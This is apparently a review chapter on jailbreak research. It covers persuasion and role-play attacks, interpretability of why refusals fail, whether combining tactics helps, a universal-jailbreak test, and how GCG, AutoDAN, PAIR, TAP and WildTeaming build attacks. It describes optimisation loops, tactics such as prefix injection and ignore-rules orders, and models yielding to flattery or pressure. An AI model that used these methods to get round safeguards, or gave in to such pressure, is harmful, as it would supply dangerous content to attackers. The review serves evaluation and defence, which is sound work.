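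Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because persuasion worked sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After three rounds, the two models differed by one request out of 50. No request had succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 by then, although the other attacks in the study hardly worked on those models either.

### What later models changed

All five of those models date from 2023. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked them how to make six regulated substances, which they chose because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

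Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that left out the persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table describes the example prompts Meincke and colleagues published and gives the average result for each persuasion principle.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
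| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A countdown is running | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask for this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

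These principles only partly match the tactics in this section. The famous scientist is a character in a scene, not a credential the user claims. The countdown comes closest to a desperate plea, but it threatens the shutdown of a computer system and doesn't involve anyone suffering. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because each one's effect depended heavily on how they worded it.

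The control column supports that warning. Compliance with prompts that contained no persuasion ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is larger than the gain from any of the seven principles. In the published examples, the control for commitment is the bare question, and models complied 47% of the time. The controls for authority and unity cast the model as a chemistry student approached by a stranger, and compliance was 25% and 23%. If the examples are typical, adding a role and a scene made these models more likely to refuse.

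In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that does not reason before answering, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller gain in the new study may mean that reasoning helps models resist persuasion, but the earlier test also included an easier request, to insult the user. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes identified the flattery as an attempt to win them over, yet persuasion still raised compliance on all three, including the Claude model. All three are among their makers' cheaper models, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

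Words such as "flattery", "guilt" and "emotional appeal" describe what the user writes, without implying that the model feels flattered or guilty. Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social pressure similarly to people. They also state that the models lack subjective experience, but their experiment measured compliance, so it could not show whether that is true.

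Meincke and colleagues say nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models, but they find training the most plausible explanation. Models learn from vast amounts of text in which people defer to experts and favour their relatives, and human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. A model could learn from this to give in to a plea, whether or not it has any inner experience.

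### What happens inside a model during role-play

A role-play prompt could succeed because the story hides the harm, so that the model processes the request as if it were harmless, or because the model detects the harm but still fails to refuse. To find out which happens, Chowdhury and colleagues examined the internals of four small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B).

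They wrote four role-play templates, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical research. Each has three components:

- a persona, with a description of the assignment
- a scenario around the request
- a suffix with the task, rules and instructions for the output

The researchers tested all eight combinations of these components and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The settings are all professional, so the templates mix role-play with something close to a false credential and are less like the DAN persona or the grandmother.

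The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests without the full templates, depending on the model and the set of requests, and an average of between 0% and 10.4% with them. The templates may not explain the whole drop, because for every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a standard system message and the role-play prompts did not.

The test of all eight combinations avoided this problem by treating the system message the same way throughout. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to a prompt that had both raised it by another 12.4 points. The persona contributed less than the name "role-play" might suggest, though compliance had less room to rise once the scenario and suffix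 were in place.

To see what happened to the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues used the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the layers. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless partners. Call this difference r for plain requests and δ for the same requests inside a template. Their score measures how much of the original difference survives:

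ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here ⟨δ, r⟩ measures how far δ points in the direction of r, and dividing by the squared length of r sets the scale. The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in that direction, and a score near 0 means little of it is left.

They calculated the score over the words of the request and over the tokens just before the answer, which mark where the model's reply begins. When role-play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but 0.09 to 0.14 over the tokens just before the answer. These figures cover three of the models on one set of requests.

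The results favour the second possibility. Activations at the request still differed consistently between harmful and harmless requests, but much less of that difference remained where the answer began. "Recognising harm" here means only that the activations differ in this way. The score also fell to between 0.26 and 0.30 when the model went on to refuse, so a weaker signal did not always lead to compliance.

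Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the model's activations without changing the prompt. When they restored the missing difference at the start of the answer, the model refused again, in some settings 100% of the time. Removing the difference from plain requests stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. They found and tested the difference on the same requests, which probably inflated these figures.

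A stricter experiment used requests that the researchers had set aside. In prompts that combined the scenario with a suffix, reversing the scenario's average effect on the activations at the start of the answer reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. These activations therefore affect behaviour. But the scenario edits also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma, so they appear to have made the models more likely to refuse in general.

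In Llama, the team traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Inserting their outputs from the scenario prompt into the prompt without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads account for only part of the scenario's effect. The suffix had its largest effects elsewhere in the network.

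These findings fit competing objectives fairly well, since the harm signal is present but other instructions seem to outweigh it. They don't rule out mismatched generalisation, because safety training could have taught the model to detect harm in many settings but to act on it only in familiar ones. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a pattern and do not claim to have found the mechanism that links the request to the refusal.

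### Separating the goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat every such prompt as a combination of a goal, what the user wants, and a framing, how the user presents it. They suppose that a model weighs several considerations and complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U.

The vector r − b holds the benefits of the task minus its penalties, one number for each consideration. The framing F sets the weights ω, and U is the threshold for complying. In an invented example, a task scores +3 for usefulness and −4 for safety, and the threshold is 0. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −1.2 and the model refuses. If a claimed profession shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total for the same task becomes 0.9 and the model complies. Farzam and colleagues offer the formula as a way to think about framing, not as a calculation they have observed in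 a model.

They did test whether goal and framing leave separate traces in the activations. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts, keeping the goal and changing the framing, or the reverse. With the plain requests added, this made 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into two parts, one that stayed similar across prompts with the same goal and another that stayed similar across prompts with the same framing.

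The separation of goal and framing was only partial. On Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the "goal" part and 18% in the "framing" part. The framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the "framing" part and 18% in the "goal" part. The researchers did not aim for complete separation, because not every framing makes sense with every goal.

The traces of goal and framing were also strongest at different layers. Farzam and colleagues conclude that models process the two through distinct pathways, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because information can be easiest to read at different layers without following separate pathways. Chowdhury and colleagues, who did intervene in the network, were more cautious about claiming a pathway.

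Farzam and colleagues used the "framing" part to build a jailbreak detector, which learns what the framing of harmless prompts normally looks like and flags prompts that differ too much. Its better version correctly classified 74% to 94% of prompts on eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector. The harmful examples were derived from prompts written by PAIR, the attacker-model method, so these rates may not hold for jailbreaks that ordinary users write.

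The approach is less promising for false credentials. The detector uses a threshold meant to flag about one harmless prompt in twenty, and many of those could come from honest users with unusual jobs or elaborate stories. A real pharmacist and an impostor can also send the same message, and a detector that uses only the message must treat them alike.

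## Whether combining tactics raises success

Some combinations of jailbreak tactics work better than any single tactic in them. But in tests that directly compare combinations with their individual tactics, many do no better than their best single tactic, and some do worse. A user might expect combining to help because tactics such as a role, a false credential and an emotional plea each change a different part of what the model reads.

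### What would count as a gain

A composite attack may owe all its success to one tactic. To show that combining helped, a tester has to compare the combination with its best single part. For two tactics A and B,

gain = ASR(A and B together) − the larger of ASR(A) and ASR(B).

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to test a combination. It also requires both tactics to be present in the final prompt, because one can erase the other. For example, if a user misspells a suspicious word and a program then paraphrases the message, the paraphrase may correct the spelling.

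To compare a combination's success rate with those of its parts, the requests, model, judge and number of attempts must be the same. A model's answer can vary from one try to the next, so a combination given many tries could beat parts given one try each through repetition alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeatedly sending unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and an estimated 42% when the researchers read them informally.

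The value of combining tactics also depends on how many attempts a user makes. Suppose tactic A works on 30% of requests, tactic B works on 20%, and a message combining them works on 40%. For someone who sends one message, combining them adds 10 points over A alone. A user who tries A and B in separate conversations would succeed on between 30% and 50% of requests, depending on how many requests both tactics work on. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that papers typically don't report this overlap, even when they publish a success rate for several versions of an attack.

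### Combination attacks in 2023

Wei and colleagues' results come close to this standard. They took 32 harmful requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, sent each one once with every attack, and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how many requests each attack succeeded on.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 |
| Dictated opening | 7 | 0 |
| Ban on refusal wording | 8 | 5 |
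| Base64 encoding | 11 | 12 |
| These three together | 18 | 21 |
| The three plus style rules | 22 | 27 |
| All of these plus a website format and further formatting rules | 30 | 26 |

The combination of three tactics broke 7 more requests on GPT-4 and 9 more on Claude than Base64, the most effective of the three, did alone. On Claude, the three tactics used separately could have broken at most 17 different requests (0 + 5 + 12), but the combination broke 21, so it broke at least four that none of the tactics broke alone. The GPT-4 figures don't show whether the same happened there, because the separate tactics could have broken up to 26 different requests.

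Adding still more tactics helped on GPT-4 but not on Claude. The largest combination succeeded on eight more requests than the next largest on GPT-4, but on one fewer on Claude. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on 317 new requests. On GPT-4, the largest combination succeeded on 93% and the smaller one on 86%. On Claude, the rates were 87% and 89%, a difference within the margin of error.

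The best choice of tactics also depended on the model. A popular role-play template called AIM, which itself combines tactics, succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, AIM succeeded 97% of the time, but the combinations in the table failed, apparently because the model could not handle such complex inputs. It gave unclear answers to 91% of the Base64 prompts, and a combination is likely to fail if the model can't read one part of it.

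### Pairs that interfere

Wei and colleagues built their combinations from tactics they expected to work well together. Bugnot and colleagues instead tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple rewriting methods, such as translation, paraphrase and fictional framing. They applied the pairs to 520 harmful requests and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model.

Most pairs of tactics worked no better than the stronger tactic alone. In some pairs, the tactics cancelled each other out or were incompatible, and only a small fraction of pairs produced a real gain. Some tactics had little effect alone but made another tactic more effective. A pair that helped on one model could fail on another.

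Testing 132 pairs on three models made 396 comparisons, so a few pairs could have come out narrowly ahead by luck. Repeating the narrow wins on new requests would help show whether they are real. But the experiment may understate what a careful person can do, because software applied one method after the other, while a person can write a role, a credential and a plea that fit the same story.

### When people choose their own tactics

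Data from real attackers are harder to interpret because people often add tactics after a simple attempt has failed, so they tend to use combinations on the hardest requests. In the invented figures below, combinations have a higher success rate than single tactics on both easy and hard requests, but a much lower rate overall.

| Requests | One tactic | Several tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
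| Hard | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Bias can also make combining tactics look more effective than it is. Skilled attackers may use more tactics and word each one better. A long conversation gives the user more chances to succeed and to use another tactic, so success and the number of tactics can rise together even if the extra tactics don't help.

Both problems affect the Sapienza challenge, where 48 students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations with Minerva-7B. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the tactics by hand and reported success for each family of tactics. A conversation is counted under every family used in it. The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals, calculated from the counts, which give the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

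| Family | Main tactics | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, planted examples, false premises | 34 of 198 | 17.2% | 13–23% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Roles, stories, harmless-looking contexts | 105 of 696 | 15.1% | 13–18% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to emotion, authority, logic or urgency | 36 of 250 | 14.4% | 11–19% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractions, split requests, very long prompts | 38 of 289 | 13.1% | 10–18% |
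| Goal conflict | Dictated openings, orders to ignore rules | 74 of 624 | 11.9% | 10–15% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of developer or administrator access | 11 of 100 | 11.0% | 6–19% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Codes, misspellings, unusual languages | 13 of 139 | 9.4% | 6–15% |
| Automatic attacks | Trigger phrases found by machine | 12 of 51 | 23.5% | 14–37% |
| Plain requests | None | 7 of 110 | 6.4% | 3–13% |

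The intervals overlap too much to rank the seven families. They are also too narrow, because the formula treats conversations as independent, but each student contributed about 28 of them.

Role-play was the tactic that appeared most often in combinations, with 331 uses. In 240 of these, the student asked the model to act as a different kind of AI. Orders to ignore earlier instructions came next (244 uses), followed by harmless-looking contexts such as academic research (240).

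The most successful pair combined prefix injection, which dictates the opening of the model's reply, with a legitimate aim placed beside the harmful one. It worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%, interval 15% to 52%). Combinations that included prefix injection succeeded in 19 of 61 conversations overall (31.1%, interval 21% to 44%). If those 61 include the 20 with the pair, the other 41 produced 13 successes (32%), so adding the second tactic made no visible difference.

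The best pair also did no better than the best single tactic, gradual escalation, in which a student started with innocent requests and made them steadily more harmful. Gradual escalation succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations where it was the only tactic (33%, with an interval of 20% to 50%). The students may have used it on different tasks from the pair, so this is not a matched comparison either.

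The DAN template, which combines a fictional frame with conflicting goals, worked in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). Giarrusso and colleagues call it the most effective composite when they exclude one task, on which students succeeded 48% of the time. The interval for DAN's success rate is 16% to 53%, so the true rate could be anywhere from barely above the average conversation's to far above it. DAN succeeded at least once on each of the four tasks where students tried it.

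The family counts also allow a rough check on whether successful students combined more tactics. Excluding plain requests and automatic attacks leaves 1,203 conversations with 2,296 family labels, or 1.91 each. The 166 successful ones have 311 labels, or 1.87 each. This assumes that automatic attacks had no other family label, as Giarrusso and colleagues describe. Successful conversations used no more families on average than the rest. The check misses students who used several tactics from one family, and it can't remove the bias from harder tasks.

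### GPT-5 as a detector

All these counts rest on human labels. Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the attacks in 91 successful conversations. They left out tasks such as revealing the hidden word, where the user's intent to harm is debatable. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak tactic or call the conversation benign.

The detector recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%), and 71 (78.0%) when the researchers gave it their list of tactics. With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had missed before and missed 2 it had caught. If the list made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how many innocent users the detector would flag, and a detector that called everything an attack would have scored 100%.

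GPT-5 was much worse at identifying which tactics had worked. On average, it named 22% of the families that the human annotators had marked, and 26% when it had the list. This is a reason for caution about Jiang and colleagues' count of six tactics per prompt in chat logs, because those labels came from GPT-4. However, GPT-4 had to list every tactic it could find, while GPT-5 had to pick out those likely to make the model comply.

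### Random and expert-chosen combinations

In the FAR.AI test of July 2026, Timm and colleagues avoided the problem of people saving combinations for hard requests. They fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance and gave each one the same initial requests. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of their 67 primitives and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers first tried every attack on eight requests in each domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half of the eight, they tried it on 24 requests in that domain, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. To meet the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, an attack had to succeed on 54 of the 72. The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

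| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so the expert's advantage was larger than the raw counts suggest. An expert-chosen attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. Expert-chosen attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

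This advantage came largely from the personas, encodings, follow-up messages and other elements the expert added to the core strategies, and from what the expert left out. Core strategies are the primitives that carry the harmful request. Both pools spread their attacks about evenly over the same 23, so the advantage did not come from picking better ones.

Repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain the successes on Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues also sent all 360 requests ten times each without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten responses passed the judge. Grok answered only 15, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude none.

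The expert's advantage is so large partly because the 75% threshold can turn a modest improvement in success rate into a large difference in the number of attacks that pass. An attack with a 70% chance of success on each of 72 independent requests would reach the threshold of 54 successes about one time in five, while one with an 80% chance would reach it almost nine times in ten. The expert's attacks had higher average success rates on both models, but not 12 or 26 times higher.

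Many of the 385 attacks that worked on Grok also share most of their parts, so they are not independent discoveries. Timm and colleagues account for this overlap in estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain tested. But the technical report gives that price for an attack universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

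Finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million valid combinations, hundreds of thousands could work without any appearing in the sample. The tests also targeted the companies' full services. Claude's service blocked every plain request before the model produced an answer, so its result may reflect the filters more than the model's training.

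### What each primitive added

To find out which parts helped, Timm and colleagues calculated a "marginal lift" for each primitive across the random attacks:

lift = success rate of attacks with the primitive − success rate of attacks without it.

The program chose the added primitives independently of one another, so attacks with a given primitive and attacks without it were otherwise similar on average. A positive lift means that adding the primitive to a random combination tended to help. The five primitives the expert favoured most all had positive lifts. Timm and colleagues also chart five that the expert never used, and these had negligible or negative lifts.

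A negative lift means attacks with the primitive succeeded less often than attacks without it. This might happen because an encoding garbles the request, a well-known phrase triggers a filter, or two instructions contradict each other. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per attack because several in a row tend to produce text the model cannot read.

Lifts also varied between targets. Some primitives helped on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped in one setting but had little effect or lowered success in another. The expert had not tailored the 500 attacks to any model or domain, so an attacker who tailored them could probably find more that work.

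The lifts cannot show whether combining tactics produces a real gain. Timm and colleagues had no set of attacks that each used a single primitive, so they could not compare a combination with its most effective primitive alone. An average lift can also hide strong interactions. A persona that raises success when combined with a story but lowers it when combined with an encoding could have a lift near zero.

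The results also come from one red-teamer, and another might have done much better or worse. The study doesn't separate skill in combining tactics from knowledge of which ones currently work. All the attacks were static, so the red-teamer could not adjust an attack after a refusal, although most people who attack a chatbot by hand can.

### A claimed profession with gradual escalation

A user can combine tactics over several messages. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) tested five-message conversations that began with general questions and ended with a harmful request. In 1,000 of these conversations, all about illegal activities, the user also claimed a relevant profession, such as law enforcement analyst. GPT-5 supplied the topics and professions for a fixed template.

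The researchers sent each final message twice, once at the end of its conversation and once alone, and included the claimed profession both times. The table gives the success rates for illegal activities, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Final message alone | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% (24.7–30.2) | 59.4% (56.3–62.4) |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% (26.2–31.8) | 43.9% (40.9–47.0) |
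| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% (0.3–1.4) | 33.5% (30.6–36.5) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% (9.8–13.7) | 24.1% (21.6–26.8) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% (9.9–13.9) | 14.4% (12.4–16.7) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% (0.0–0.6) | 1.7% (1.1–2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% (0.8–2.2) | 0.2% (0.1–0.7) |

The earlier messages raised success by 12 to 33 points on four of the OpenAI models. On GPT-4o Mini, claiming a profession barely worked without them. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the earlier messages did not raise success.

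Kumarappan and Mujoo tested a claimed profession alone and combined with an escalating conversation. This shows what the conversation added but not what the profession added, because every version of the test included the profession. A full test would also need a plain request and the escalation alone. Even the effect of escalation isn't completely isolated, because the user also stated the profession in the fourth message, so the claim appeared twice in the full conversation.

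In the other 500 conversations, the user asked for offensive content and pretended to be confused instead of claiming a profession. The earlier messages had mixed effects, from a gain of 9.6 points on GPT-5 Nano to a loss of 10.6 on GPT-5 Mini. Whether the same kind of build-up helps or hurts can therefore depend on the type of request.

The judge for illegal activities was lenient, since any actionable detail counted as a success. In one published example, GPT-4o Mini explained that burglars watch for empty homes and wear gloves, which is not specialist knowledge. Kumarappan and Mujoo also chose their templates after trying many alternatives, so the success rates are for a tuned attack, not for a typical user who claims to have a particular job.

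### Number or choice?

The choice of tactics seems to matter more than the number. Benchmark results from *MT-JailBench* (2026) support this, because the researchers exchanged components between two automated multi-message attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, instead of simply adding more. After measuring which components mattered most, they combined Crescendo's method of writing prompts with XTeaming's methods of refining them and steering the conversation. The new attack had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models, ahead of both originals. However, these components are steps in an automated procedure, not tactics such as a role or a plea.

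The FAR.AI comparison is the strongest evidence about tactics that people invented, but Timm and colleagues did not hold the number of primitives equal between the random and expert-chosen attacks. If the expert's attacks had more or fewer primitives, that could account for some of the difference in success. A cleaner experiment would compare random and expert-chosen combinations of exactly two, three or four primitives. Grouping the 1,000 random attacks by number of primitives and checking whether the larger ones succeeded more often could provide a partial answer.

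Combining tactics can help, since Wei and colleagues found requests that Claude v1.3 would answer only when tactics were combined. But an extra tactic can also lower success, so the number of tactics in a prompt is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The target model can matter more than the number or choice of tactics. Of the same 500 expert-chosen attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

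## How algorithmic attacks are built and what they produce

The FAR.AI researchers finalized all their attacks before testing began. By contrast, most algorithmic attacks use a program that writes a prompt, scores it and uses the score to write a better one. The main designs differ in what they start from, how they score a prompt and how much access to the target model they need.

### GCG and the search for a suffix

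*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the optimisation attack GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that it keeps changing until the model is likely to answer.

A request can have many possible answers, so the program can't easily calculate how likely the model is to give one. GCG calculates the probability that the reply will open by agreeing and repeating the request. The quantity it tries to reduce is

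L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix).

For example, suppose the model gives the opening's three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, so L is 2.41 (using natural logarithms). If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.27 and L falls to 1.31.

This goal comes from a tactic people were already using, which is to dictate how the answer should begin. Zou and colleagues describe the handwritten version as only marginally successful. GCG doesn't need a written instruction, because it can use any string that makes the opening probable. The opening has to repeat the request, because otherwise a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject to something harmless.

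A program cannot adjust a token slightly, as it could the brightness of a pixel, and trying every possible replacement would take too long. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how each replacement would change L, and makes a shortlist from those estimates. It then calculates L exactly for a random selection from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and repeats the process. To make a universal suffix, GCG starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. It can also optimise the suffix against several models at once.

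Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to optimise the suffix on open-weight models and hope that it transfers. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues made this way succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to OpenAI's models was easier because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

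Transfer was less successful in a later test. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) took GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna and found that 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on a January 2024 version of GPT-4. OpenAI may have improved its defences by then, but the suffixes, requests and judge also differed from those in the earlier test.

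### Perplexity

The suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easier to detect. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes some continuations much more likely than others. A string of unrelated fragments has very high perplexity.

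A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a threshold. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter with a threshold based on plain harmful requests. The filter reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2. A handwritten DAN template worked as often with the filter as without it. The template had a perplexity of 23, compared with an average of 1,532 for the GCG prompts made for Vicuna.

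Lowering the threshold can catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages, since computer code, error logs and languages the scoring model knows poorly can be unpredictable too. A threshold low enough to catch jailbreaks written in ordinary prose would probably block many ordinary messages, because Creo and colleagues found the two about equally predictable.

### AutoDAN's evolution of a human template

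AutoDAN avoids the filter by keeping the prompt readable. It starts from a handwritten DAN template, which a language model rewrites into many variants. The program scores each variant by the same measure as GCG, the probability that the target model begins its reply by agreeing. It keeps the best prompts unchanged and makes new ones by swapping sentences between high-scoring prompts and having the language model reword some of the results.

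The program also scores each word by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms. It stops when the target's reply contains no standard refusal phrases, or after a set number of rounds. The output is a fluent variation on the original template. AutoDAN needs the probabilities that the target assigns to a chosen reply, but not gradients. Few closed services provide those probabilities in full.

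On Llama 2, the handwritten template succeeded on 2.3% of requests and AutoDAN's versions on 60.8%. On Vicuna, the rates were 34.2% and 97.7%. These figures count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but a stricter check by a language model gave similar results. AutoDAN's prompts also worked on other requests more often than GCG's. On Vicuna, a prompt made for one request succeeded on 81% of the next twenty with AutoDAN and 31% with GCG. Liu and colleagues optimised each GCG suffix for a single request, so this comparison doesn't test the universal suffixes that Zou and colleagues designed to work across many requests.

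Liu and colleagues also measured how much the human template contributed. On Llama 2, a simpler version of AutoDAN had a success rate of 41.5% when it started from the DAN template and 27.3% when it started from a different prompt of similar length. This comparison probably understates the value of human material, because the other prompt also told the model to act as an assistant that answers every question, which is already a basic jailbreak. Adding the language model's rewording and the word-level search raised the rate to 60.8%.

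Liu and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt for these tests, which gave both AutoDAN and GCG an advantage. They report that AutoDAN performs poorly when the model has a strong system prompt.

### PAIR and TAP

PAIR, the method that Chao and colleagues introduced, needs only to send prompts and read the replies. A person gives the attacker model a goal and instructions for writing jailbreaks, and the program then repeats four steps:

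1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, then tries again.

The attacker model receives all its previous attempts and writes an assessment of what to improve, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran many of these loops in parallel and found that trying many starting points with a few revisions each generally works better than revising a few prompts many times.

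PAIR's instructions come in three versions, based on role-play, logical appeals and "authority endorsement". The last two are among the forty persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues tested. People therefore choose the broad strategies, while PAIR writes and revises the attacks automatically.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends this loop into a tree search. At each step, the attacker model writes several revisions of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the goal. The program sends the rest to the target, scores the replies and keeps the best prompts to branch from next. Like PAIR, TAP needs only the target's replies. In Jiang and colleagues' count, its prompts contained about as many tactics as PAIR's.

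PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna, using an average of 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%, using about 256,000 queries per request. These counts exaggerate the practical difference, because GCG's queries are calculations on the attacker's own copy of the model, while PAIR can send its queries to a company's service. Even so, a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took an average of 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

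PAIR's success rate varied widely between target models. It jailbroke Gemini Pro on 73% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 on only 4%, Claude 1 on 3% and Claude 2 on none.

The judge's errors could distort these rates in either direction. Chao and colleagues found that, on 100 responses labelled by experts, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. PAIR stops at the first reply the judge flags, so every failed attempt is another chance for a false success. If each of ten failed replies had an independent 7% chance of being flagged, at least one would be flagged about half the time. However, the judge flagged none of Claude 2's replies in up to 90 attempts at each of 100 requests, so it probably makes this mistake much less often when the reply is a clear refusal.

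### WildTeaming's recombination of users' tactics

Jiang and colleagues mined tactics from chat logs and used them to build an algorithmic attack called WildTeaming. The program picks several tactics at random and has a language model rewrite a harmful request using them. One filter then removes prompts that have drifted off topic, another removes those whose request is no longer harmful, and the program sends the rest to the target. Like PAIR, it needs only query access, but it does not use the target's replies to revise a prompt. If a prompt fails, it tries a new combination of tactics.

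The researchers compared WildTeaming with the other methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B. The comparison is from 2024 and does not show how well these methods work on current models.

| Attack | Requests broken | Queries per success | Perplexity | Distinct successes per request (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 2.82 | 8.65 | 4.4 |
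| PAIR | 94.3% | 3.55 | 9.42 | 3.0 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | not given | 13.74 | 1.0 |
| GCG | 89.9% | not given | 4,062.57 | not given |

The methods have very similar success rates, with PAIR succeeding on only two more requests than WildTeaming. The perplexity column shows the difference between gibberish and prose much more clearly. These perplexity scores were calculated with Vicuna, while Liu and colleagues used the older GPT-2, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Language models wrote the WildTeaming and PAIR prompts, which may help explain why the prompts were so predictable to another language model.

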